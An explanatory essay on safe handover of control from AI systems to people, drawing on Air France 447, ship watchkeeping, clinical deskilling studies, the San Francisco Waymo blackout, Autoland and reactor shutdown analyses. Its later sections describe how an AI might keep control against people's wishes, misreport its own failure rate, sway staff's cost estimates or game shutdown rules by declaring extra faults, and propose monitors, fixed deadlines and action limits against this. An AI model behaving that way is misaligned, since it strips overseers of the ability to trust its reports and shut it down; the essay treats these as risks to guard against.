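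The ten seconds also depend on the system still working. After a severe failure, the system may start the minimum risk manoeuvre at once, and the regulation allows for the possibility that it can no longer meet all the requirements.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was cruising over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected and an alarm sounded. Within about two seconds, one of the two co-pilots in the cockpit said he had the controls. Less than four and a half minutes later, the Airbus A330 hit the ocean, killing all 228 people on board.

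According to the 2012 final report by France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, the co-pilot had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to almost 38,000, losing speed until it stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. By the time all the airspeed readings had recovered, about a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was already stalling. Holding roughly the same nose angle and engine power as before would probably have kept it flying safely.

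The crew had formal authority and time to respond, since the aircraft was flying level at a great height. But they lacked the skill, because neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. They also lacked information, because they got no clear message that the airspeed readings disagreed. The stall warning was misleading because it stopped when the measured speed became very low and started again when the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose. Surprise and a heavy workload used up their spare capacity. The captain, who had been resting, came back after about a minute and a half and couldn't work out what was happening either.

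It became unclear who had control. Both co-pilots moved their control sticks at times, and because the sticks weren't linked, neither could feel what the other was doing.

The autopilot requested a handover, transferred control and released it at the same moment, without briefing the crew or checking that they could fly the aircraft. Holding the nose angle and engine power steady doesn't require an airspeed reading, so a simple fallback might have done it for a minute while a screen explained the problem. That would have given the crew much more time than the two seconds in which the co-pilot took over, though turbulence could have made it harder to hold the aircraft steady.

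### Handing over the watch on a ship

Ships' officers hand over control every few hours. The STCW Code, which sets international standards for seafarers' training and watchkeeping, forbids officers to hand over the watch if they have reason to believe that the relieving officer can't carry out the duties effectively. In that case, they must also notify the master. Relieving officers have to check the ship's position, course and speed, and at night they can't take over until their eyes have adjusted to the dark. If the ship is manoeuvring to avoid a hazard, the handover waits until the manoeuvre is complete.

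The last of these rules suits an AI well. If the AI is halfway through reducing the flow into the column, it should normally finish before handing over, as long as it is still working properly. The requirement to notify the master is also useful, because it means someone other than the AI and the operator has to decide what to do. A plant would need a named person in that role at all times.

The ban on handing over to an unfit person is harder for an AI to follow. An officer whose relief arrives drunk can usually stay on the bridge for another hour, but an AI with a failing power supply may have only minutes. The AI might also misjudge the person, for example by mistaking a slow reply for confusion when the operator is carefully reading the instruments.

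A bigger problem is that an AI could use the rule as a reason to keep control against people's wishes. The rule should therefore apply only when the AI is asking someone to take over. When a person decides to take control, the AI can state its doubts and alert the supervisor, but it shouldn't be able to block the transfer. Similarly, under Regulation 157, the driver can always override the system.

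### What hospitals learned from a fixed briefing

Hospital doctors hand over patients at the end of a shift, and a forgotten detail can cause a serious error. The I-PASS programme trains them to cover the same five points each time. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer and colleagues, 2014) reports a study of the programme covering 10,740 patient admissions at nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada.

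| Per 100 admissions | Before I-PASS | After I-PASS |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that was not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Harm that better handovers could not have prevented showed no statistically significant change, which makes it less likely that patients were healthier in the second period. The spoken handover took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after. But the study had no control group, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included training, observation and a campaign to change habits, so the five points alone may not explain the improvement.

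The five points translate easily to the column:

- Illness severity: the column is unstable and getting worse.
- Patient summary: snow has cooled the vessel, and the AI opened the steam valve further ten minutes ago.
- Action list: check the lower level every two minutes.
- Situation awareness and contingency plans: if that level passes 70%, cut the flow into the column.
- Synthesis by the receiver: the operator repeats the main points and asks questions.

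The last point is the most valuable for an AI, because it reveals a misunderstanding while the AI can still correct it. On flight 447, asking the pilots "What will you do first?" might have exposed their confusion, if something else had been flying the aircraft while they answered.

Two doctors share similar training, and each can examine the patient independently. If an AI has misread a sensor, an operator who correctly repeats its summary will repeat the error, unless separate instruments reveal it. A briefing of two and a half minutes is too long for a car that gives its driver ten seconds to take over, so most of the explanation has to come before the takeover request, for instance through a display that always shows what the car is about to do.

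### When a person is too slow

If a person's takeover time is longer than the grace time, a better alarm or briefing may not make the takeover fast enough. The balancing robot from earlier can go without control for at most 0.7 seconds. The fastest average in Zhang and colleagues' review was 0.69 seconds, and that was only the time to a first action, under experimental conditions. Naming a person as the successor can then make the system more dangerous. Designers may leave out an automatic fallback, believing they already have one, and the person may be blamed for failing at a task that nobody could have done.

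A person who can't control the process may still be able to choose its goal. At the highest level of automation that Mascherona and colleagues describe, the machine makes all the control decisions and people make only strategic ones, such as when to carry out maintenance. Nobody could keep the robot upright by remote control, but its owner could tell it to put down its load and crouch. The operator who lives three hours from the column could authorise a shutdown by phone within minutes.

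Making such a choice takes less skill than running the process, so more people can do it. They still need good information, which Cruise's response team lacked when it classified the robotaxi collision as minor.

A person who authorises a stop also needs a controller to carry it out. If only the AI can do that, the authorisation has no effect once the AI fails. The system also needs a default for when nobody answers. For the column, the default might be to enter the holding mode after five minutes without a decision, which would give the operator up to four hours to get there.

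## Keeping enough able people in reserve

A person can take over from an AI only if they still know how to do the job and nobody else needs them at the same time. Both conditions tend to become harder to meet while the AI works well, because people stop practising and employers see less reason to keep them.

### The hardest cases with the least practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how automation erodes the skills of the operators it relies on. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including abnormal situations. But operators learned to handle the process by doing the routine work that is now automated. When something goes wrong, they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but they are likely to be less skilled and busier.

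Skilled operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and make it swing back and forth. Physical skill fades without use, especially the sense of when and how far to adjust, so a former expert who has only watched for some time may control the process like a beginner. They may also be unable to tell whether a fault or their own last correction caused a swing.

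Fading skill therefore lengthens the takeover time, and it can also shorten the grace time, because a weaker correction has to start sooner.

Operators also lose track of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking over. Watching a screen is a poor substitute, since even motivated people can't stay effectively attentive for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a column's heater is slowly clogging, an AI might keep opening the steam valve further. The levels would look normal until the valve was fully open, and the operator would then take over a column with no correction left. A display of how much correction the AI is using would give an earlier warning.

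In 1983, many of the people watching automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge warned that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. Her paper is a short argument based on earlier research and doesn't measure how quickly skill fades. The best recent measurements come from medicine.

### Doctors who got used to AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera on a flexible tube through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the exam.

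*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The team compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in about the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience.

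| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the team adjusted for patients' age and sex. Even with AI, the doctors did no better than they had before it was introduced.

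The study can't show that AI caused the fall, because the centres didn't assign doctors at random to work with or without it. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, after Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres could see more of the patients on their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that tiredness or haste might explain the result. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, although these were rare.

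Later results are more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients in the first phase and 27.2% in the last, a difference that could easily be chance. The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but showed no clear gain or loss between the first phase and the last. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) also found no decline in examinations without AI over three years at one Japanese centre. However, doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss.

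Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect may therefore wear off once the AI has gone. Even a temporary effect would be a problem at a plant, where operators need to perform well in the first hour. None of these studies included people who had stopped doing the job altogether. The doctors all went on guiding the tube and looking at the screen, while an operator whose AI sets every valve may not touch the controls for years.

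The Polish figures also raise doubt about the usual remedy, which is to schedule periods of work with the AI off. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend this in a letter to the same journal, published under the same title. But the Polish doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI after it arrived, far more practice than any plant would schedule, and their detection rate fell anyway. If AI did cause the fall, the doctors probably lost attention rather than ability, and unassisted work alone didn't restore it. Van de Sande and colleagues also recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, which would at least reveal a decline. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution yet.

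### What manual ability remained at the Japanese plant

The AI at the Japanese plant took over in stages. It learned on a simulated version of the plant, and engineers then checked its choices against past and live data. According to Yokogawa (2022), the checks included whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. In the next stage, described in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the AI proposed valve settings and operators typed them in. It controlled the valves directly only after that.

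The plant kept its existing control system, so operators still had their screens, and in 2022 it still had people who had set those valves from experience. Some manual ability therefore remained at the start. It is less clear how much remains now, because experienced operators retire and anyone hired since the AI took over may never have run the column by hand. Yokogawa reported savings in steam and labour, but not how often operators still practised or how long they would need to take over.

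Going back to the stage in which operators typed in the AI's settings would keep them practiced at using the controls, but Bainbridge warned that an operator who follows a computer's advice gets no practice in thinking. It would be better for operators to write down their own setting before looking at the AI's. This uses no extra steam, because the AI stays in control. But operators also need to run the column themselves to learn to deal with the results of their own choices.

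### Drills with the AI switched off

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Where that isn't possible, she wrote, the employer has to provide a simulator. A simple one can teach how the process generally behaves, but training fast reactions takes an accurate one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training should cover general strategies as well as particular responses. The simulator used to train the Japanese plant's AI could presumably train people too.

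A programme for the column might look like this, with invented intervals:

| Exercise | How often | What it trains or tests |
|---|---|---|
| The operator chooses a valve setting before seeing the AI's | Every shift | Judgement |
| Simulated storms, failed sensors and faults that only the trainer knows about | Monthly | Diagnosis and unfamiliar situations |
| Manual control in the reduced mode, with the AI ready to step in | Four hours a month per crew | Control of the real column |
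| The supervisor switches off the AI without warning, along with its displays and alarm sorting | Twice a year | Time to stable manual control |
| Three days without the AI | Once a year | Staffing, tiredness and coordination |

The drills should remove everything the AI provides. An operator may be able to set the valves but be lost without the screen where the AI summarises two hundred readings. Newer staff may not even know the normal manual settings.

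Each drill should have a target time for reaching stable manual control, measured from when the AI is switched off to when the operator has shown that the levels are steady. The operator in the previous section needed 33 minutes, so the target might be 35. That would be too slow in the normal mode, where an operator who can apply only a fifth of the AI's corrective force has 12 minutes. The same operator has about 46 minutes in the reduced mode, so the first drills should take place in that mode. Until operators can reach stable control in under 12 minutes, the plant has to rely on its simple controllers if the AI stops without warning.

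A more demanding proposal, the 72-hour test, is that a site should be able to operate for three days without AI, under stress, with the staff now on the rota and no special preparation. A three-day test reveals problems that a short drill misses, such as a poor handover at four in the morning or a neighbouring unit that also relied on the AI. To pass, a hospital would have to keep treating patients, while a chemical plant could shut down in good order and stay safe. The 72-hour limit is also arbitrary. Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, so a site that can't stop would need a plan for much longer than three days.

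Someone on shift must be allowed to switch the AI off without asking a distant specialist. Switching it back on should be harder. After a real failure, engineers must first find the cause and check the repair. The AI can then return as an adviser while the operators run the column, which is useful practice for them, and compare its suggestions with their own decisions. If that goes well for, say, a week, the AI can take control in the reduced mode and later at full production.

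### What practice costs

People who practise a task that the AI does better will do it worse for a while, and someone bears the cost. At the Japanese plant, the AI used 40% less steam than manual control, so manual control uses about 1.67 times as much as the AI. If five crews each ran the column by hand for four hours a month, that would be 20 hours out of about 730, and steam use would rise by

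(20 ÷ 730) × 0.67 ≈ 1.8%.

An hour of manual control in every 12-hour shift would raise it by 5.6%. Some product might also fail its quality checks. A plant can probably afford the monthly sessions, given that an operator who has forgotten how to run the column could cause an accident.

In medicine, practising without the AI can harm patients. After the AI arrived in the Polish centres, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with it and 22.4% without it. If the whole difference is due to the AI, switching it off for one examination in ten would leave about three more patients in every thousand with an undetected adenoma. Even if this practice prevented the entire fall of 6 percentage points, it would lead doctors to find more adenomas overall only if the AI was unavailable for at least about 5% of examinations. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of randomised trials in which AI raised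 detection by 8.1 points, which would raise that threshold to over 13%. Few hospitals would accept such an unreliable system, so doctors should do most of this practice on recorded examinations. Experienced doctors like those in Norway, whom the AI didn't clearly help, may be able to practise without it on real patients without missing more adenomas.

One badly handled failure could do far more harm than many hours of clumsy practice. Operators can limit the risk of practice by doing it in mild weather, with the AI watching and ready to take back control. But people can behave differently when they expect help. In an experiment on breast screening that Budzyń and colleagues mention, the people reading the images detected less when they expected computer support. Operators therefore also need to practise with no rescue available, and they should do this in the simulator.

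### How many people one column needs

Running the column by hand for 72 hours takes three eight-hour shifts a day, so the plant needs at least three able operators. People fall ill, travel and resign. If each trained operator has an 80% chance of being available, a plant with only three will have all of them about half the time. With five, the chance of having at least three is 94%, and with six it is 98%.

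These figures assume that operators' absences are independent. But the snowstorm that upsets the column can also block the roads and keep several operators away at once, which is a common-cause failure. In bad weather, a plant could keep two able operators within walking distance or ask the previous shift to stay.

A company with many machines can share its reserve among them. This is cheaper and works well as long as the machines need help at different times.

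### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had driverless taxis all over the city. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state's utilities commission that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for an answer. Waymo told reporters that answers usually came quickly and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Cyprus Mail. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed the usual number. Answers slowed, and some cars sat waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

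In those eleven hours, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they were classed as unable to proceed without outside help. Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars. Waymo cautioned that the 1,593 stops include ordinary traffic delays and that not all of them were at dark lights. The 96% figure also doesn't measure how long the cars were in the way, because it counts a two-minute stop the same as a forty-minute one.

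The city described the consequences in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Emergency dispatchers, who were already handling about 40% more calls than on an average day, phoned Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. They spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, most of it on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company himself. Meanwhile:

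- At the burning substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews.
- A stationary Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.
- At another fire, a Waymo car blocked a fire crew. A dispatcher who called for its removal was still on hold ten minutes later.
- Waymo cars blocked public transport at least seven times and delayed one vehicle by 41 minutes.

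The city's records are incomplete because its staff were busy with the emergency, and the records don't fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout. Still, SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents with driverless vehicles, compared with six the previous Saturday. The dispatchers kept calling the hotline until about 8 p.m., roughly two hours after Waymo suspended its service.

Waymo called the blackout a novel challenge, but there had been a smaller warning on 8 June 2025. According to SFMTA, dispatchers needed five calls and 38 minutes on the same hotline that day, and the company dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

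At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised for its poor communication. It said it had not suspended the service sooner because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, The Voice of San Francisco reported. By then, the company had introduced an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a blacked-out area so that cars there send fewer requests for help. It had also given hotline staff more training and begun to sort problems by urgency. But it declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has per vehicle or when it would have more capacity, according to SFCTA.

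San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them. Philip Koopman, who analysed the Cruise collision, and the robotics researcher Missy Cummings told reporters that companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. The blackout supports their view, even though the cars' driving software still worked and most cars needed only a yes-or-no answer. An earthquake could also block streets and cut the phone network. The cars would then need far more help from people who might not be able to reach them.

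### What happens when everyone asks at once

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. It hasn't published how many requests they received during the blackout or how long each took, so the other figures in this example are invented. Suppose all 70 are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds. Together they can answer

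70 × 2 = 140 requests a minute.

At 130 requests a minute, the cars hardly wait. At 200 a minute, the queue grows by 60 every minute. After half an hour, 1,800 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait

1,800 ÷ 140 ≈ 13 minutes.

So a rise of about half in the number of requests turns a wait of seconds into one of many minutes. (A queue of 1,800 would take a larger fleet than the 829 cars in San Francisco, since each car waits for one answer at a time. In a smaller fleet the queue would stop growing sooner, but only because most of the cars were already stuck.)

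The company can add staff, reduce the number of requests or suspend the service. How well each works depends on when it starts:

| Response | If it starts at once | If it starts after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,800 waiting after half an hour | The queue keeps growing by 60 a minute |
| 30 more operators | No growth, but nothing to spare | The queue stays at 1,800 and the wait falls to 9 minutes |
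| 60 more operators | No lasting queue | The queue clears in 30 minutes |
| 40% fewer requests | No lasting queue | The queue clears in 90 minutes |
| Suspension, which leaves 50 requests a minute | No lasting queue | The queue clears in 20 minutes |

Thirty extra operators can prevent the queue but can't clear it once it has formed, so people who need half an hour to log in are much less useful than people already at their desks. Marking blacked-out areas, as Waymo does, should reduce the number of requests without adding staff. But the cars then make more decisions without an operator's approval, so the company has to be sure that operators would nearly always have approved them.

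Suspending the service works fastest in this example, but cars keep sending requests because they still have to cross dark junctions to get off the road. If the company suspends the service after 10 minutes, 600 requests are waiting and the queue clears in about 7 minutes. If it waits 55 minutes, roughly the time between the surge and the suspension in San Francisco, 3,300 requests are waiting and the queue takes another 37 minutes to clear. This may partly explain why most of the city's reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

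The order in which operators answer requests also matters. Suppose 4 of the 200 requests each minute come from cars that are blocking an emergency vehicle. If the operators answer those first, the other cars wait only about 20 seconds longer. But the company has to know which cars those are, and in San Francisco the people who could have told it were on hold.

Plants can run into the same problem with far fewer requests, because each request takes much longer to handle. Suppose a company runs ten columns with the same AI and loses it on all ten at once. The holding mode gives operators four hours, and shutting a column down by hand takes one operator two hours. Each operator can shut down two columns in time, so the company needs five operators already on site. An operator who lives three hours away would arrive too late to shut down even one. Automatic shutdown equipment on each column could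 stop all ten at the same time.

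## Choosing what to do when the AI must leave and no one can take over

Suppose a blizzard has closed the roads to the plant for two days. The AI that runs the distillation column keeps crashing and restarting, and eventually it won't restart. The automatic shutdown equipment has frozen, the simple controllers have lost a level sensor, and the backup AI has the same fault as the main one. Nobody on site can run the column by hand. Staff can still cut the steam themselves, but if they do it now, the water in the pipes will freeze and burst them. If they wait and the AI fails while the column is hot and full, it may move the valves the wrong way and let hot liquid escape.

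### Five choices

| Choice | When it is best | At the column |
|---|---|---|
| Stop now | The AI is likely to fail soon or is already doing damage, and stopping would do less harm | Staff cut the steam and accept the burst pipes |
| Continue unchanged | A successor will arrive very soon, or the AI is partway through a step that is dangerous to interrupt | The AI carries on for 20 minutes until a snowplough brings the operator |
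| Continue with a reduced task | Help is far away, and doing less makes a failure rarer or less harmful | The AI cuts production and keeps less hot liquid in the column |
| Steer towards a safer point | The AI can probably reach a state in which stopping or handing over does little harm | The AI empties the column and drains the pipes, then stops |
| Split the duties | No successor can do the whole job, but several can each do part of it | One person reads the level gauge, another works the steam valve, and the distant operator directs them by phone |

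A plant can combine these, for example by cutting production while the column drains.

Continuing unchanged makes sense for a short time, just as a ship's officer finishes a manoeuvre before handing over the watch. It is also tempting because no one has to decide anything. But uncertainty about the fault isn't a good reason to continue. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* advises against letting high-risk work continue unchanged merely because the system hasn't yet worked out what kind of fault it has.

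Splitting the duties makes successors easier to find, because each one needs skill, information and authority for only a small part of the job. But people and systems working on separate parts can interfere with each other. If the AI and the person at the steam valve both respond to the same rise in pressure, they may cut the heat by twice as much as they should. Each valve therefore needs a single controller, and one person has to direct the whole effort.

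### Stopping now or preparing to stop

A simple calculation can help to choose between stopping now and steering towards a safer point. Let an escape of hot liquid count as a harm of 100. On the same scale, stopping now costs 30, and stopping after five hours of draining costs 2. Suppose the AI fails at an average rate of *h* per hour. The chance that it fails during the five hours is 1 − e^(−5*h*), so the expected harm of preparing (each outcome's harm multiplied by its probability, then added up) is

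100 × (1 − e^(−5*h*)) + 2 × e^(−5*h*) = 100 − 98e^(−5*h*).

The decision rule is to prepare if this is less than 30, and otherwise to stop now.

| Failure rate *h* (per hour) | Chance of failure within five hours | Expected harm of preparing | Harm of stopping now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 11 | 30 | Prepare |
| 0.067 | 29% | 30 | 30 | Either |
| 0.2 | 63% | 64 | 30 | Stop now |

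The break-even rate of 0.067 corresponds to one failure every 15 hours on average. In general, if a failure costs *H*, stopping now costs *N*, and stopping after *t* hours of preparation costs *P*, the break-even rate is

*h* = (1/*t*) ln[(*H* − *P*)/(*H* − *N*)].

The same formula shows how long the preparation can take before it stops being worthwhile. At a failure rate of 0.02 the limit is about 17 hours, and at 0.2 it is about 1 hour and 40 minutes.

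Reducing the AI's task can change which option is better. If the AI fails at a rate of 0.2 in full production but only 0.05 when it has less to do, the expected harm of preparing falls from 64 to 24, which is less than the expected harm of stopping now.

The result also depends heavily on how bad the worst outcome is. If an escape of hot liquid counted as 300 instead of 100, the break-even rate would fall to about 0.02. The option with the lower expected harm can also carry a risk that people would refuse to take. At a rate of 0.02, preparing has the lower expected harm but a 10% chance of the worst outcome. If that outcome could kill someone, the plant might set a separate limit on its probability. A limit of 1% would rule out five hours of preparation unless *h* was below 0.002.

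### Why preparing to stop differs from carrying on

At a failure rate of 0.02, one more hour of normal operation adds about 2 to the expected harm, while stopping now causes 30. Someone who compares only these two numbers will choose another hour. The numbers are the same an hour later, so that person will keep choosing another hour and never stop. After 18 hours the expected harm has reached 30, and the plant still has to stop. After a week, the chance that the AI has failed is 97%.

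Preparation is worth its risk because it makes stopping less harmful. Draining the column reduces the harm of stopping from 30 to 2, an average of 5.6 an hour, and adds less than 2 an hour in expected harm. Once the column is empty, further delay only adds risk. If stopping at a given moment would cause harm *C*, waiting another hour is worthwhile only if it lowers *C* by more than about *h* × (100 − *C*).

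Waiting for a successor passes this test if the successor is on the way, because each hour brings a safe handover closer, but not if everyone is only hoping that the roads will reopen.

### Aircraft that flew themselves in an emergency

The crash of Helios Airways flight 522 in Greece on 14 August 2005 shows what can happen when automation carries on with no plan for ending the task. The cabin failed to pressurise after take-off from Cyprus, and the pilots lost consciousness. The autopilot followed the programmed route towards Athens and then circled for more than an hour, until the engines began to run out of fuel. A flight attendant reached the controls in the last minutes but couldn't save the aircraft, and all 121 people on board died. The autopilot worked normally throughout, but nobody had set it up to land without the crew.

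Garmin, a maker of aircraft electronics, sells a system called Autoland that is designed to end the flight safely instead. It takes control if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft or if anyone on board presses a button. It then picks an airport, flies there, contacts air traffic control and lands. It also gives passengers instructions for getting out safely, according to SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'*.

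Garmin Autoland's first real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet over Colorado. FLYING Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* describes how the system activated itself and landed the aircraft at an airport near Denver. Nobody was hurt.

Both pilots were conscious, though some headlines presented this as a landing without pilots. They had put on oxygen masks and, because the flying conditions were complex, chose to watch the system instead of switching it off. The aircraft's operator said the pilots were ready to take over if the system malfunctioned. So the case is an example of split duties, with automation flying the aircraft and people acting as its backup.

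The landing is also weak evidence that Autoland is reliable. More than 2,500 aircraft now carry the system, but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency. A system that failed half the time would have a 50% chance of succeeding in its only emergency, so the case for Autoland rests mainly on its certification and testing. The F-16 that pulled out of a dive over Arizona is a clearer case of automation acting because no person could, but it only had to do so for seconds.

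### Reactors that may be safer running

Nuclear engineers have used calculations to study a real version of this choice. US reactors usually have to shut down if staff can't repair a failed safety system within a set time. But if the failed system removes decay heat, shutting down puts the plant in a state where it needs that system.

In *Technical Specification Action Statements Requiring Shutdown*, Mankamo, Kim and Samanta (1993) compared the risk of shutting down the Grand Gulf reactor in Mississippi with the risk of keeping it running during repairs. One of the systems they studied supplies cooling water to emergency equipment and has three separate parts. With one part out of action, the running reactor was about seven times as likely as usual to suffer core damage in any given period. Even so, shutting down was safer only if the repair would take more than about three days.

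With all three parts out of action, the rate of core damage rose almost 10,000-fold. Even so, shutting down was about three times as risky as running the reactor for the average repair time, because the plant had so little working cooling equipment left. A more serious fault can therefore weaken the case for stopping at once if it also damages the equipment needed to stop.

Mankamo, Kim and colleagues, in *Technical Specification Action Requirements for AFW System Failures*, examined a different cooling system in four reactor designs and again found that shutting down was riskier than continuing to run over the usual repair time. They explain that the risk jumps at first, because idle equipment has to start and the change itself can upset the plant, then falls slowly as the decay heat declines. As with the column, stopping brings a large risk at the start, while continuing adds a smaller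 risk every hour. With two pumps broken at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, the initial risk of shutting down was more than ten times that of continuing.

In the Grand Gulf study, Mankamo and colleagues warn against trying a repair, running out of time and then shutting down, because the plant then bears the risks of both waiting and shutting down. If two or three parts of the water system have failed, they suggest allowing two days for repairs. If, after the first day, staff don't expect to restore at least one part by the end of the second, they should begin shutting down immediately. Mankamo and colleagues would also cut the time allowed for reaching cold shutdown from 36 hours to 12.

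These are calculations from the 1990s for particular plants, not a record of accidents. They are a reason to compare the two risks before writing an "if in doubt, stop" rule. They don't show that keeping a plant running is usually safer, since most faults leave the cooling systems intact.

### When the AI itself is suspect

The calculation for the column is only as accurate as the estimate of *h*. The AI may have the most information about its own condition, but people have little reason to rely on its estimate if they doubt its judgement. The fault that corrupts its readings may also corrupt its self-checks, or its training may have given it a goal it can pursue only while it stays in control.

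Suppose the true failure rate is 0.2 but the AI reports 0.02. The plant then prepares instead of stopping, which raises the expected harm from 30 to 64. If the true rate is 0.02 and the AI reports 0.2, the plant stops instead of preparing, which raises the expected harm from 11 to 30. In this example, the underestimate adds 34 to the expected harm and the overestimate adds 19, so people should lean towards the higher figure.

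The AI can also distort the decision without affecting *h*. If it persuades staff that stopping now would cost 80 instead of 30, the break-even rate rises from 0.067 to 0.32, and preparing looks right even at a rate of 0.2. Engineers should therefore work out the cost of an emergency stop before anyone needs the figure, using data that doesn't come from the AI.

**Outside estimates.** *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists warning signs that a separate monitor could count, such as repeated replanning, frequent interventions by a safety filter and a growing number of human corrections. A rise in these can show that the safety margin is shrinking even when no single event counts as a failure.

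The people who interpret such signs also need some independence from the AI. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analyse the use of AI coding agents inside AI companies and argue that the tools and criteria for judging an AI's safety should be independent of that AI. They also describe how a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation along with its code may confirm the explanation instead of judging the code. Staff at the column should therefore read the gauges before the AI's summary.

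To be 95% confident that *h* is below 0.067, the plant's staff would have to watch the AI run for about 45 hours in its present condition without a failure, but the whole preparation takes five hours. They therefore have to rely on evidence from before the emergency, such as how long other copies lasted after they developed the same fault.

Even a long record is weak evidence about an AI that may be working against its overseers, since the AI could behave well until misbehaving would do the most damage. The formula is valid only if failures come at random, and here they wouldn't.

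**Limits on what the AI can do.** If nobody can estimate *h*, the plant can at least restrict the AI's commands. Carlucci and colleagues propose that an AI that can't be shut down safely should pause its safety-relevant actions until people restore the ability to shut it down. An irreplaceable controller can't follow that rule literally, because pausing those actions would cause the harm. A workable version would allow only actions that bring a safe stop closer. At the column, a simple device could let the AI close the feed valve further but not reopen it, and open the drains no faster than a set rate. Hot liquid could still escape, but the AI would have fewer ways to cause that.

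**Limits fixed in advance.** The NRC sets a timetable for shutting down a reactor that can't meet its safety requirements. The plant has one hour to reach hot standby, six more to reach hot shutdown and 30 more to reach cold shutdown, unless staff correct the problem first. The NRC explains that these times allow a controlled shutdown, which puts less stress on the equipment and lets operators coordinate with the electricity grid. The timetable gives operators time to prepare, and because it is fixed in advance, nobody has to negotiate it during the emergency.

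A fixed limit can also force the wrong choice, judging by the Grand Gulf figures. In *Technical Specification Improvement for Combustion Engineering Plants to Risk-Inform Requirements* (2006), the NRC asked for comments on using risk assessment to revise the conditions that lead to an urgent shutdown at one family of reactors. But flexible limits encourage gaming. Mankamo and colleagues point out that if a plant gets more time for several failures than for one, staff who are late with a single repair have a reason to declare another failure. An AI that wanted to stay in control could exploit the same loophole by reporting extra faults.

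**The process should stop at a deadline even if the preparation isn't finished.** For the column, a timer could cut the steam after six hours, allowing five for the preparation and one for delays. The AI must not be able to reset it. Staff should also stop the process at once if, after two and a half hours, a gauge that the AI can't alter doesn't show the column half empty. Only a named person can grant an extension, and only on evidence that doesn't come from the AI. Otherwise repeated extensions could turn the preparation into indefinite operation. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* similarly recommends limiting automatic recovery attempts, which here would mean a maximum number of restarts.

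The person on shift also needs the authority to stop early. Carlucci and colleagues count an order to shut down an AI as unsafe if it comes too early or too late, and they identify the organisation's decision procedure as one cause of delay.

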